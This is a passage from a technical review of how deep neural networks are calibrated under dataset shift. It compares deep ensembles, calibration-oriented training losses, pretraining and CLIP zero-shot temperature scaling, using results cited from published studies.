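Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, compared ensembles with recent Bayesian methods on six tasks with natural shifts, including identifying animals photographed by cameras in new places, classifying satellite images and detecting toxic comments. For five of the tasks, they fine-tuned a pretrained network, meaning they took a network already trained on other data and trained it further on the task.

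Besides ECE, they report a signed version, overall accuracy minus average confidence, which is negative for an overconfident model. Its absolute value was close to ECE for most models, because a model was usually overconfident on nearly all its predictions or underconfident on nearly all of them.

Most Bayesian methods describe the uncertainty around one trained set of weights, while a deep ensemble uses several sets of weights and ignores the uncertainty around each. Seligmann and colleagues trained several Bayesian networks and averaged them, which generally improved both accuracy and calibration by a significant margin. On CIFAR-10, they also compared the methods with a nearly exact Bayesian calculation that takes far more computation. Modern methods that use one set of weights came closer to it than deep ensembles did, so closeness to Bayesian inference probably does not explain why ensembles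 work well.

Fine-tuning large language models was the exception, because ensembles did poorly there. Variational inference in the last layer, one of the weaker methods in the 2019 benchmark, was much more accurate than other methods. The best calibration came from SWAG, which records a network's weights at intervals during training and fits a normal distribution to them.

Fine-tuned members all start from the same pretrained weights and so may make the same mistakes, which could explain the failure. This cannot be the whole explanation, because averaging generally helped on the image tasks, which also used pretrained networks. Shared weights may also explain why ensembles had mixed results in the cloud tests of Lehmann and colleagues, where all members used the output of one frozen network. If cloud removes the useful signal from that output, every member loses it.

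The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, but notes that their advantage narrows once the individual members are calibrated. The benchmarks it cites for their superiority date from 2019 and 2020, so they are weak evidence about the fine-tuned models that many developers now use.

### Cost and cheaper substitutes

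Each added member takes as much compute as the first, but five gave most of the benefit in the 2019 benchmark. The Brier identity explains why. If the members are independent draws from the possible training runs, the expected variance among M of them is (1 − 1/M) times the variance among all possible runs. Two members should therefore give half of the largest possible improvement, five 80% and ten 90%.

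The ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues fit this closely. The last two columns give the share of the ten-network ensemble's improvement in Brier score that each smaller ensemble achieved and the share the formula predicts.

| Networks | Error (%) | NLL | Brier score | Share achieved | Share predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 0.959 | 0.317 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20.5 | 0.867 | 0.294 | 55% | 56% |
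| 3 | 19.7 | 0.836 | 0.286 | 74% | 74% |
| 5 | 19.1 | 0.809 | 0.280 | 88% | 89% |
| 10 | 18.7 | 0.789 | 0.275 | 100% | 100% |

BatchEnsemble reduces the storage. All members share one weight matrix W in each layer, and member k multiplies it entry by entry with a matrix built from two short vectors:

$$W_k = W \circ (r_k s_k^{\top})$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks store 4,000,000 weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble stores 1,008,000. BatchEnsemble still needs the computation of four networks for each prediction. In Wen and colleagues' tests, with four members and standard training, BatchEnsemble's ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 12.9%, compared with 9.8% for a deep ensemble. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images it was 19.1%, compared with 13.8%.

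Distillation also reduces computation by training a single network to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities, so each prediction takes only one run. However, the network learns to match the ensemble only on the inputs used for distillation. If those inputs come from the source distribution, the network may not reproduce the ensemble's lower confidence after a shift.

### Where every member is wrong

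Averaging does not help when all members give the same wrong answer with high confidence. In the test on letters by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. Every network had learned to classify a vertical stroke as a 1, and starting from different weights did not change that.

The same can happen in regions without training data. Wen and colleagues trained four small networks on five clusters of points. The ensemble was extremely confident nearly everywhere except at the boundaries between classes. It was extremely confident even around the centre, where its confidence should have been lower. Very far from the data, each member's confidence approaches 1, by the result of Hein and colleagues, so the ensemble's confidence approaches the share of members that vote for the winning class. That share is 0.6 when five members split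 three to two and 1 when all five agree.

The stamped scans are the extreme case. Five networks trained only on unstamped scans all learn that a bright patch is a tumour. If the new machine prints negatives, all five make the same wrong prediction on every scan, so the ensemble is as confident as its members. Adding a sixth network trained on the same scans would not help.

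## Training losses designed for calibration

Developers can train a single network with a loss that limits its confidence, which avoids the compute needed to run several. The usual loss is the NLL of the correct class, which papers on training often call cross-entropy. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Devil is in the Margin* that training on it leaves the correct class's logit far above the rest, since a wider gap always lowers the loss. Most of the losses below limit that gap or reduce how strongly training widens it. Like deep ensembles, they use no information about the target.

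### What each loss does to the logits

Label smoothing softens the training labels. If y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the network trains on

$$\tilde y_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With label smoothing at ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the correct class gets a target of 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. (Some papers divide ε among the other nine classes only, which gives the correct class 0.90.) The NLL against these labels is smallest when the network's probabilities equal them. The correct class's logit is then ln(0.91/0.01) = 4.51 above each of the others, and any wider gap raises the loss.

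The entropy penalty, which Pereyra and colleagues proposed in 2017, subtracts a multiple of the prediction's entropy H(p) from the NLL:

$$L = -\log p_y - \beta H(p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best logit gap of 1/(βp_y), where p_y is the probability of the correct class. For β = 0.1 and ten classes, the gap is about 10 and the confidence is 0.9996. The entropy term therefore restrains a network much less than label smoothing of the same nominal strength. It can change the loss by at most β log K, whereas the label-smoothing loss grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero.

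Focal loss, introduced by Lin and colleagues in 2017 for detecting objects in images, multiplies the NLL by a factor that shrinks as the network gets better at an example:

$$L = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y$$

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, show that its gradient in the last layer is the NLL gradient times

$$g(p_y,\gamma) = (1-p_y)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,p_y(1-p_y)^{\gamma-1}\log p_y$$

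For γ = 3 this multiplier is 1.29 at p_y = 0.1, about 1 at 0.25, 0.39 at 0.5 and 0.004 at 0.9. Focal loss therefore has a slightly larger gradient than NLL on examples the network gets badly wrong, and almost no gradient on examples it already classifies correctly with high confidence. The loss is still smallest at p_y = 1, but its gradient becomes small well before p_y reaches 1.

Mixup, the blending of images and labels described earlier, uses a random weight λ between 0 and 1 for each pair of examples:

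$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

For an image that blends 70% cat and 30% dog, the training loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. This limit applies only to blended images, but confidence on ordinary images also falls, probably because the network's output changes gradually between one image and another.

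| Loss | Best logit gap, ten classes | Confidence at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | Unlimited | 1 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 4.51 | 0.91 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.9996 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | Unlimited, but with a weak pull | 1 |
| Mixup, on a 70/30 blend | 0.85 between the two blended classes | 0.70 |

### The entropy bound for focal loss

Mukhoti and colleagues explain the effect of focal loss with an inequality. Let q be the distribution of the label over classes, which is usually 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The general form of the loss is the sum below, and Bernoulli's inequality, (1 − p)^γ ≥ 1 − γp for γ ≥ 1, bounds it from below:

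$$L_f = -\sum_k (1-p_k)^{\gamma} q_k \log p_k \;\ge\; -\sum_k q_k\log p_k + \gamma\sum_k q_k\,p_k\log p_k$$

Every p_k log p_k is zero or negative and no q_k exceeds 1, so replacing q_k by 1 in the last sum can only lower the right-hand side. That sum then equals −H(p). The remaining term, −Σ q_k log p_k, is the divergence of p from the labels plus the entropy of the labels, which is never negative. Therefore

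$$L_f \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \gamma H(p)$$

Here KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the prediction matches the labels. The right-hand side resembles the entropy penalty with β = γ, so to lower it, a network has to fit the labels while keeping its predictions spread out.

However, the bound is loose, and minimising focal loss need not minimise the right-hand side. With ten classes and γ = 3, the right-hand side is smallest when the correct class has a probability of about 0.27, while focal loss is smallest when that probability is 1. The fading gradient better explains what happens in training.

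Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If 80% of patients with a given set of symptoms are ill, a network that minimises NLL predicts 0.80 for them, but one that minimises focal loss with γ = 3 predicts about 0.59. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 gives 0.77, because it pulls every probability towards 1/K. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge this problem with focal loss and note that it disappears when each label is certain, because the best prediction is then the label itself. Real inputs are often ambiguous, and a well-fitted focal-loss network would be underconfident on those.

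Focal loss improved calibration on source data. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and found that the rise in test NLL late in training came entirely from misclassified images, on which the network kept growing more confident. The rise was much smaller with focal loss. They recommend γ = 5 for examples where the correct class has a probability below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, this schedule reduced ECE from 17.5% with NLL to 4.5%, at almost the same error rate. After temperature scaling, ECE was 3.4% with NLL and 2.0% with focal loss.

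One test of focal loss on CIFAR-10-C measured how well the entropy of a prediction separates clean images from images with the strongest Gaussian noise, as an AUROC. A ResNet-110 scored 0.78 with NLL, 0.72 with label smoothing and 0.85 with focal loss, and a Wide ResNet scored 0.81, 0.71 and 0.87. Temperature scaling changed none of the focal-loss results by more than half a percentage point. Training on the Brier score, which is proper, gave 0.84 and 0.85. A high AUROC means that predictions grow less certain on noisy images, but it does not measure calibration, and the networks may still have been far too confident on those images.

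### Losses that target calibration directly

Krishnan and Tickoo built a loss that compares certainty with accuracy. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, call a prediction certain if its entropy is below a threshold, set midway between the average entropies of right and wrong answers early in training. Each answer then falls into one of four groups: accurate and certain (AC), accurate and uncertain (AU), inaccurate and certain (IC), or inaccurate and uncertain (IU). The loss, known as AvUC, is

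$$L_{\mathrm{AvUC}} = \log\left(1 + \frac{n_{AU}+n_{IC}}{n_{AC}+n_{IU}}\right)$$

If 70 of 100 answers are accurate and certain, 10 accurate and uncertain, 12 inaccurate and certain, and 8 inaccurate and uncertain, the loss is log(1 + 22/78) = 0.25. The loss is zero when the network is certain about every accurate answer and uncertain about every inaccurate one. Counts have no useful gradient, so the method replaces each count with a sum of smooth weights based on confidence and entropy, and adds the result to the ordinary loss.

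The table shows the average ECE of an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 over 16 kinds of distortion. The second row is for the same network with its outputs adjusted by a temperature, which was fitted to held-out source data by minimising AvUC.

| ECE (%) by severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 4.6 | 9.8 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 23.6 | 31.5 |
| NLL, then a temperature fitted with AvUC | 2.1 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 11.8 | 15.0 | 27.7 |
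| Trained with AvUC | 3.4 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 23.2 |

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error more than training with a calibration loss up to severity 2, but training reduced it more from severity 3. At severity 5, training removed about a quarter of the error and temperature scaling an eighth, which still left an ECE of 23%.

Krishnan and Tickoo mainly propose combining the AvUC loss with variational inference. Ovadia and colleagues had not managed to get variational inference to work on ImageNet, but Krishnan and Tickoo did by choosing its starting weights from data. The combination had a lower ECE than a deep ensemble on strongly distorted images and similar accuracy.

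ECE itself makes a poor training loss, because a small change in confidence usually leaves a prediction in the same bin and so gives no gradient. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), let each prediction belong to several bins at once. If ξ_j is the centre of bin j, a prediction with confidence c belongs to it with weight

$$u_j(c) = \frac{e^{-(c-\xi_j)^2/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{-(c-\xi_m)^2/\tau}}$$

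Soft-binned ECE divides each prediction among the confidence bins, using weights that approach ordinary binning as the parameter τ shrinks. With 15 bins and τ = 0.01, a confidence of 0.95 belongs 48% to the top bin, 38% to the next and 13% to the third. The accuracy and average confidence of each bin become weighted averages, which gives the soft-binned ECE a gradient everywhere. It can supplement the training loss, or replace the NLL when fitting a temperature.

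They also revised AvUC, because in their experiments the original loss gave badly calibrated networks unless it was combined with variational inference. They suspect the cause is the loss's confidence weights, which make an inaccurate and certain answer count less when the network gives it a higher probability. The loss therefore rewards extra confidence in such answers. Their result conflicts with Krishnan and Tickoo's table above, which shows an improvement on an ordinary network. The difference between a ResNet-20 and the larger Wide ResNet may explain the conflict. The revised loss, soft AvUC, drops the confidence weights and replaces the threshold with a gradual transition.

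On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, focal loss with soft AvUC had an ECE of 1.6%, compared with 9.1% for NLL and 5.4% for NLL with temperature scaling. Its accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 78.7% for NLL. These ECE figures use a root-mean-square version, which gives higher values than the standard one. Plain focal loss had a higher ECE than the soft objectives on ordinary CIFAR images, but it was better calibrated on the shifted sets CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Soft AvUC was slightly better than the other losses on ImageNet and its shifted versions. All the losses compared on ImageNet-R had ECEs between about 22% and 24%, compared with 2% to 4% on ordinary ImageNet images.

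Karandikar and colleagues conclude that training for calibration works better under shift than training with NLL and then applying temperature scaling, but they do not recommend a particular loss. Fitting the temperature to soft-binned ECE instead of NLL also helped in most of their shifted tests and requires no retraining.

### Blurring right and wrong answers

A loss can improve calibration while making confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, a property called refinement. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, observe that if a network is overconfident in every bin, lowering every confidence reduces its ECE without improving the ranking. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing reduced the AUROC of a ResNet-50 from 0.94 to 0.73 and also worsened its calibration, raising ECE from 2.7% to 3.8%.

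They repeated the comparison on natural shifts. CIFAR-10.2 is another set of new photographs in the CIFAR-10 classes. The CIFAR results are for a VGG-16 and the ImageNet results are for a ResNet-50.

| Training | CIFAR-10.1: ECE (%) | AUROC | CIFAR-10.2: ECE (%) | AUROC | ImageNet-V2: ECE (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 11.3 | 0.86 | 16.3 | 0.83 | 8.1 | 0.85 |
| Label smoothing | 6.8 | 0.77 | 11.3 | 0.74 | 3.6 | 0.84 |
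| Entropy penalty | 10.2 | 0.84 | 15.6 | 0.82 | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Mixup | 6.9 | 0.85 | 9.8 | 0.80 | 5.5 | 0.85 |
| Focal loss | 10.5 | 0.81 | 14.6 | 0.78 | 4.8 | 0.83 |

Every loss lowered ECE on all three sets, and almost every one lowered AUROC too. Label smoothing had the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10.1, but a hospital that accepts a model's most confident answers and sends the others to a physician would have reason to avoid it on similar data. The entropy penalty had little effect on the CIFAR sets, consistent with the weak limit it puts on the logits.

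Mixup had the best balance. It lost at most three points of AUROC and had the highest accuracy and the lowest Brier score on all three sets. Thulasidasan and colleagues reported in 2019 that mixup makes networks much better calibrated than ordinary training. Singh and colleagues, who credit that study with showing that mixup also helps to detect unfamiliar images, were surprised that it did not improve refinement on these milder shifts. Wen and colleagues found that mixup harmed the calibration of ensembles on ordinary images, which is a further reason to test it in the exact setup a developer plans to use.

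The loss of refinement was small on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because their ImageNet network had not memorised its training data (78% training accuracy, against nearly 100% on CIFAR-10). A network that fits every example reaches the smoothed target on all of them, so it gives easy and hard images the same gap. On ImageNet the network never reaches the target for many examples, so their gaps still differ.

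### Less for temperature scaling to correct

The same loss of information limits what post-hoc calibration can do. Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), compared NLL with regularised losses before and after temperature scaling. The table gives their ECE values for a ResNet-32 on images and a small convolutional network on text.

| ECE (%), before → after scaling | NLL | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
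|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

In every row, NLL was the worst loss before scaling and the best after it, although its margin over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 was negligible. Focal loss also reduced accuracy, with the largest drop on 20 Newsgroups, from 73% to 59%.

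Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the logits of the training images. They measured each image's difficulty by the epoch after which the network always classified it correctly. With NLL, the largest logits spread over a wide range and partly reflected this difficulty. With label smoothing, they fell into a narrow band whether the network had learned the image early or late. For example, if a two-class network has a logit gap of 12 on easy images and 4 on hard ones, a temperature of 3 gives confidences of 0.98 and 0.79. If label smoothing has moved both gaps to 2.94, every image has a confidence of 0.95, and no temperature can give the easy and hard images different confidences.

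Inverse focal loss does the opposite of focal loss, using a factor (1 + p_y)^γ to give confident examples more weight. It made networks more overconfident, but after temperature scaling their ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was lower than with NLL.

This finding conflicts with that of Mukhoti and colleagues, whose focal-loss networks remained better calibrated after scaling. The studies used different networks and different values of γ. Wang and colleagues also chose the strength of each loss by its ECE on the test data before scaling, which makes the regularised losses look better before scaling and may make them look worse afterwards. After scaling, the differences in both studies are mostly a point or two. Neither study shows which approach is better under shift, since Wang and colleagues tested only source data and left dataset shift to future work.

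### Why the blind spot remains

The argument about stamped scans applies unchanged to all these losses, because they are averages over source examples and are the same whether the new machine prints positives or negatives. Most of them also have a disadvantage compared with temperature scaling, because they are computed on the training set rather than on held-out data. A network that has memorised its training set is right on every example in it, so perfect calibration there means a confidence of 1. Karandikar and colleagues needed a special training schedule to benefit from their objectives in that situation.

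Suppose a new loss calibrated the network in the earlier two-class example on the source data, with no temperature. The logit gap on that data would be 2.20 instead of 4. If the shift again shrinks the gap by a quarter and lowers accuracy to 0.70, the calibration error is 0.14, the same as with the source-fitted temperature. A training loss helps more than a temperature only if it changes how the gap responds to shift, or if it lowers confidence further than the source data require.

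Lowering confidence too far on source inputs often improves calibration under shift. If the loss leaves the source gap at 1.8, the network's confidence on source inputs is 0.86, which is 0.04 too low. On shifted inputs the gap is 1.35 and the confidence 0.79, so the calibration error falls from 0.14 to 0.09. The loss has no information about the target, and it helps only because shift usually makes image networks more overconfident. This would explain why the focal-loss network tested by Karandikar and colleagues was underconfident on ordinary CIFAR-100 images but among the best calibrated on corrupted ones. Where shift does not increase overconfidence, or the network was underconfident to begin with, lowering confidence makes calibration worse.

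A recent comparison shows the same pattern. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, train a network and its calibrator together. In the simplest version, the calibrator is the network's final layer, which learns more slowly than the earlier layers, so the method adds one setting and needs no held-out data. The table gives results for a ResNet-101 on ordinary and corrupted images.

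| | CIFAR-10: NLL | CIFAR-10-C: NLL | CIFAR-10-C: Brier | CIFAR-100: NLL | CIFAR-100-C: NLL | CIFAR-100-C: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.64 | 2.03 | 0.45 | 2.98 | 5.70 | 0.92 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.38 | 1.19 | 0.41 | 1.78 | 3.32 | 0.81 |
| Label smoothing | 0.43 | 1.03 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 2.54 | 0.71 |
| Joint training | 0.38 | 1.57 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 2.88 | 0.77 |

Joint training had by far the lowest NLL on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, but label smoothing had the lowest on corrupted ones. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing had a higher NLL than temperature scaling before the shift and a lower NLL after it, but this reversal did not occur in Brier score. Joint training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 74% to 69%, which NLL and the Brier score both penalise. The plain network's NLL on CIFAR-100-C was higher than 4.61, the NLL of uniform guessing.

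The best method on CIFAR-10-C in this study was ordinary matrix scaling rather than any of the losses, with an NLL of 0.84 and a Brier score of 0.36. On CIFAR-100 its fit did not converge, as in the 2017 comparison on ImageNet. The shifts here are all synthetic corruptions. A later section covers a test of label smoothing with the entropy penalty on eight datasets with natural shifts.

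## Pretraining and model family, 2019 to 2024

Most of the networks trained with these losses started from random weights. Developers now usually fine-tune a network pretrained on a large general dataset. Pretraining can provide information that is missing from the source examples and so from any loss computed on them. For instance, a network pretrained on scans from many machines may already have been trained on stamped scans.

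### Early evidence on images and text

In 2018 He and colleagues argued that pretraining on ImageNet mostly saves time, because networks trained from scratch reach similar accuracy if trained long enough. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, replied that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They pretrained Wide ResNets on a low-resolution ImageNet for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned them for 10 epochs on CIFAR or 20 epochs on the 200-class Tiny ImageNet. They compared these with networks trained from scratch on the same tasks for 100 epochs.

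| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE from scratch (%) | 2.9 | 10.3 | 7.0 |
| ECE with pretraining (%) | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| AUROC for spotting unfamiliar images, from scratch (%) | 91.5 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| The same, with pretraining (%) | 94.5 | 83.1 | 73.9 |

The kind of pretraining data hardly mattered. On CIFAR-10, the root-mean-square calibration error was 3.1% after pretraining on photographs of places, 2.9% after pretraining on ImageNet, and 6.4% when training from scratch.

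All these calibration errors were measured on source images, before temperature scaling. The pretrained networks trained on the task for a tenth to a fifth as long as the networks without pretraining. Guo and colleagues had found that overconfidence builds up late in training, so some of the gain may come from the shorter training.

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) measured calibration after a dataset shift. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two language networks with 110 million parameters each, pretrained on large collections of text. Both are transformers, in which every layer combines information from all parts of the input. For comparison, they trained two older and much smaller networks, DA and ESIM, in which only the word representations were pretrained.

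Each network was trained on one dataset and tested on another. The first task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with test sentences from new genres. The second was to recognise paraphrases, with training on Quora questions and testing on Twitter posts. The third was to choose the most plausible of four continuations of a situation, with testing on HellaSWAG, whose questions were designed to make pretrained models fail.

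| Accuracy / ECE after the shift (%) | Inference, new genres | Paraphrase, Twitter | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 57.1 / 8.8 | 83.4 / 9.8 | 32.5 / 40.4 |
| ESIM | 60.9 / 12.8 | 84.0 / 8.4 | 32.1 / 19.6 |
| BERT | 73.5 / 7.0 | 87.6 / 8.5 | 34.5 / 12.6 |
| RoBERTa | 78.8 / 3.6 | 86.7 / 9.6 | 41.7 / 11.9 |

On source data, the two pretrained networks had ECEs between 1.8% and 2.7%. After the shift, they were better calibrated than the older networks on two of the tasks, but on the Twitter data, pretraining raised accuracy without improving calibration.

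Pretraining did not make a source-fitted temperature reliable either. Temperatures fitted on source data ranged from 0.99 to 1.39, but the best temperatures for HellaSWAG were 3.61 for BERT and 2.77 for RoBERTa. Temperature scaling halved BERT's calibration error on the new genres, where the fitted temperature was 1.20 and the best was 1.41, but left its calibration error on HellaSWAG at about 13%. Label smoothing improved calibration under shift and worsened it on source data, as it had on images. It reduced RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.9% to 2.1% but raised it on source data from 1.8% to 8.8%.

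### The survey of 180 image models

Minderer and colleagues published the largest comparison of models in 2021, with 180 image classifiers from 16 families, each tested on 79 datasets. A family is a set of networks of different sizes that share a design and a training method. These are the main ones:

| Family | Design | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | Labelled images |
| MLP-Mixer | Fully connected layers only | Labelled images |
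| BiT | ResNet | Labelled images |
| ResNeXt-WSL | ResNet variant | Social media images, with hashtags as labels |
| SimCLR | ResNet | Images without labels |
| CLIP | ResNet or transformer | Images with captions |
| AlexNet | Early convolutional network | None |

Unlike ViT and MLP-Mixer, ResNets and AlexNet are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Every network except CLIP was trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. Minderer and colleagues fitted temperatures on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and tested on the other 40,000 and on shifted datasets.

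On ordinary images, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were both more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the networks of 2017, so the trend Guo and colleagues had described no longer held. Within most families, larger networks were more accurate but had slightly higher ECE. After temperature scaling, ViT was clearly better calibrated than BiT at any given accuracy, and BiT was clearly better calibrated than SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL.

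The effect of size reversed under shift. As the distortions of ImageNet-C grew more severe, ECE rose in every family, but more slowly for larger networks, and more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families. The families also kept the same order under natural shifts. If no other network beat a given one on both accuracy and ECE on ImageNet, the same was true on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

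Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration on source data is a poor guide to calibration after a shift. They compared ways of getting probabilities out of the same network design, whereas Minderer and colleagues compared designs, so the two results need not conflict.

Across test sets, calibration error and classification error rose and fell together in every model family. This is partly because a network that is more accurate after a shift has less room to be overconfident. Average confidence cannot exceed 1, so a network that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.10 on average, while one that is right 40% of the time can be overconfident by as much as 0.60.

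### How much pretraining data matters

BiT networks come in versions pretrained on three datasets of very different sizes, which allowed a direct test of how pretraining dataset size affects calibration. The table gives their ECE on ordinary ImageNet images after fine-tuning and temperature scaling.

| Pretraining images | BiT-R50x1 | BiT-R101x3 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
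| 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

More data consistently raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. The larger datasets also came with longer training, so Minderer and colleagues varied dataset size and training length separately. The number of images again had no clear effect on calibration. Longer pretraining made networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. For BiT-R101x3, the error rate fell from 23.2% to 17.6% and ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.028.

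These results are compatible with those of Hendrycks and colleagues, who compared models with and without pretraining, evaluated on small datasets before scaling. The BiT test compared models with different amounts of pretraining, evaluated on a large dataset after scaling. It used only ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it does not show whether pretraining on 300 million varied images helps when the inputs change.

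### The case for architecture

Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture helps explain why some model families are better calibrated than others, because model size and the amount of pretraining data do not account for the difference. Changing the size of a BiT network moves it along the BiT curve of accuracy against calibration but never onto the ViT curve, and changing the amount of pretraining data does not move it onto the ViT curve either. The two best-calibrated families are also the two without convolutions. They call this a hint and ask for further work.

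The survey by Minderer and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of architecture, because each model family combines an architecture with its own training setup. ViT and BiT, for example, differ in both. Some of the results suggest that training affects calibration. BiT, SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL are all ResNets or close variants, yet their calibration differs even after temperature scaling, and the clearest difference between them is the kind of labels used in pretraining. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was strongly underconfident before scaling, and Minderer and colleagues suspect that label smoothing during training was the cause. Separating the two effects would require training several architectures on the same data with the same settings.

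*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) weakened the case for transformers by finding that recent convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt can be as robust and reliable as the best transformers, with neither family clearly better.

### Choosing between accuracy and calibration

Larger networks in a family are usually more accurate but slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images, so a developer may have to choose between accuracy and calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared networks on selective prediction, where the user rejects the least confident answers. Each rejection carries a fixed penalty, and each wrong answer that is accepted carries a larger one. The largest BiT network had an error rate 0.08 lower than the smallest and an ECE 0.009 higher, and its total penalty was lower at every rejection rate up to 70%. They also compared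 a ResNeXt-WSL network with a ViT whose error rate was 0.03 higher and whose ECE was 0.03 lower. The ResNeXt-WSL network had the lower total penalty in most settings.

This analysis gives calibration little chance to matter, because with a fixed share of answers to reject, only their ranking counts.

Calibration matters when the user sets a confidence threshold based on the costs of mistakes and rejections. If a mistake costs five times as much as a rejection, accepting only answers with a probability of being right above 0.8 minimizes the average cost. Suppose an overconfident network assigns a confidence of 0.85 to answers that are right 70% of the time. The user accepts them at an average cost of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 each, when rejecting them would have cost 1. Minderer and colleagues note that real cost structures may give different results from theirs.

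### CLIP without task training

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network trained together to match pictures with their captions. To use it as a classifier, one writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class. The logit of a class is 100 times the cosine similarity between the representations of the image and the phrase. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it requires no training on the task.

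If an image has a similarity of 0.27 to "dog" and 0.25 to "cat", multiplying by 100 gives logits that differ by 2 and a confidence of 0.88. The factor of 100 comes from matching captions, so there is no reason to expect it to suit classification.

In *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) fitted one temperature per CLIP network on ImageNet and applied it to other datasets with different numbers of classes. The best temperature hardly changed between datasets or prompt phrasings. It was about 1.35 for one network and about 1.55 for another, and the latter would lower the confidence in the example to 0.78. The table gives the average ECE over three datasets.

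| CLIP's image network | Image–caption pairs | Uncorrected (%) | Temperature from ImageNet (%) | Temperature from the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 400 million | 6.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 2 billion | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 15 million | 26.7 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 12 million | 26.6 | 6.2 | 3.3 |

The ResNets were far worse calibrated, but they also learned from far fewer captions, so this comparison cannot separate architecture from data either.

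*An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to 35 vision-language models. Its test sets included the drawings in ImageNet-R and a set of sketches. Before temperature scaling, the vision-language models were not clearly better calibrated than ordinary networks trained on ImageNet. After scaling with a temperature fitted on ImageNet photographs, the vision-language models' average ECE fell to 0.05, while the ordinary networks' average rose to 0.15.

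About 50 labelled images were enough to fit the temperature, even for tasks with 1,000 classes. The labels did not need to match those of the target, since fitting on CIFAR-10 also reduced calibration error on ImageNet-R. Tu and colleagues fitted the temperature using only synthetic images, one per class, which an image generator made from a language model's descriptions of the classes. On sketches, this lowered the average ECE over four sets of classes from 0.17 to 0.07.

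The impossibility results concern what can be guaranteed for every shift, so a temperature fitted on photographs can still work on sketches without contradicting them. CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web, which probably include many drawings and sketches, so the shift is smaller for CLIP than for a network trained only on photographs.

### What fine-tuning does to CLIP

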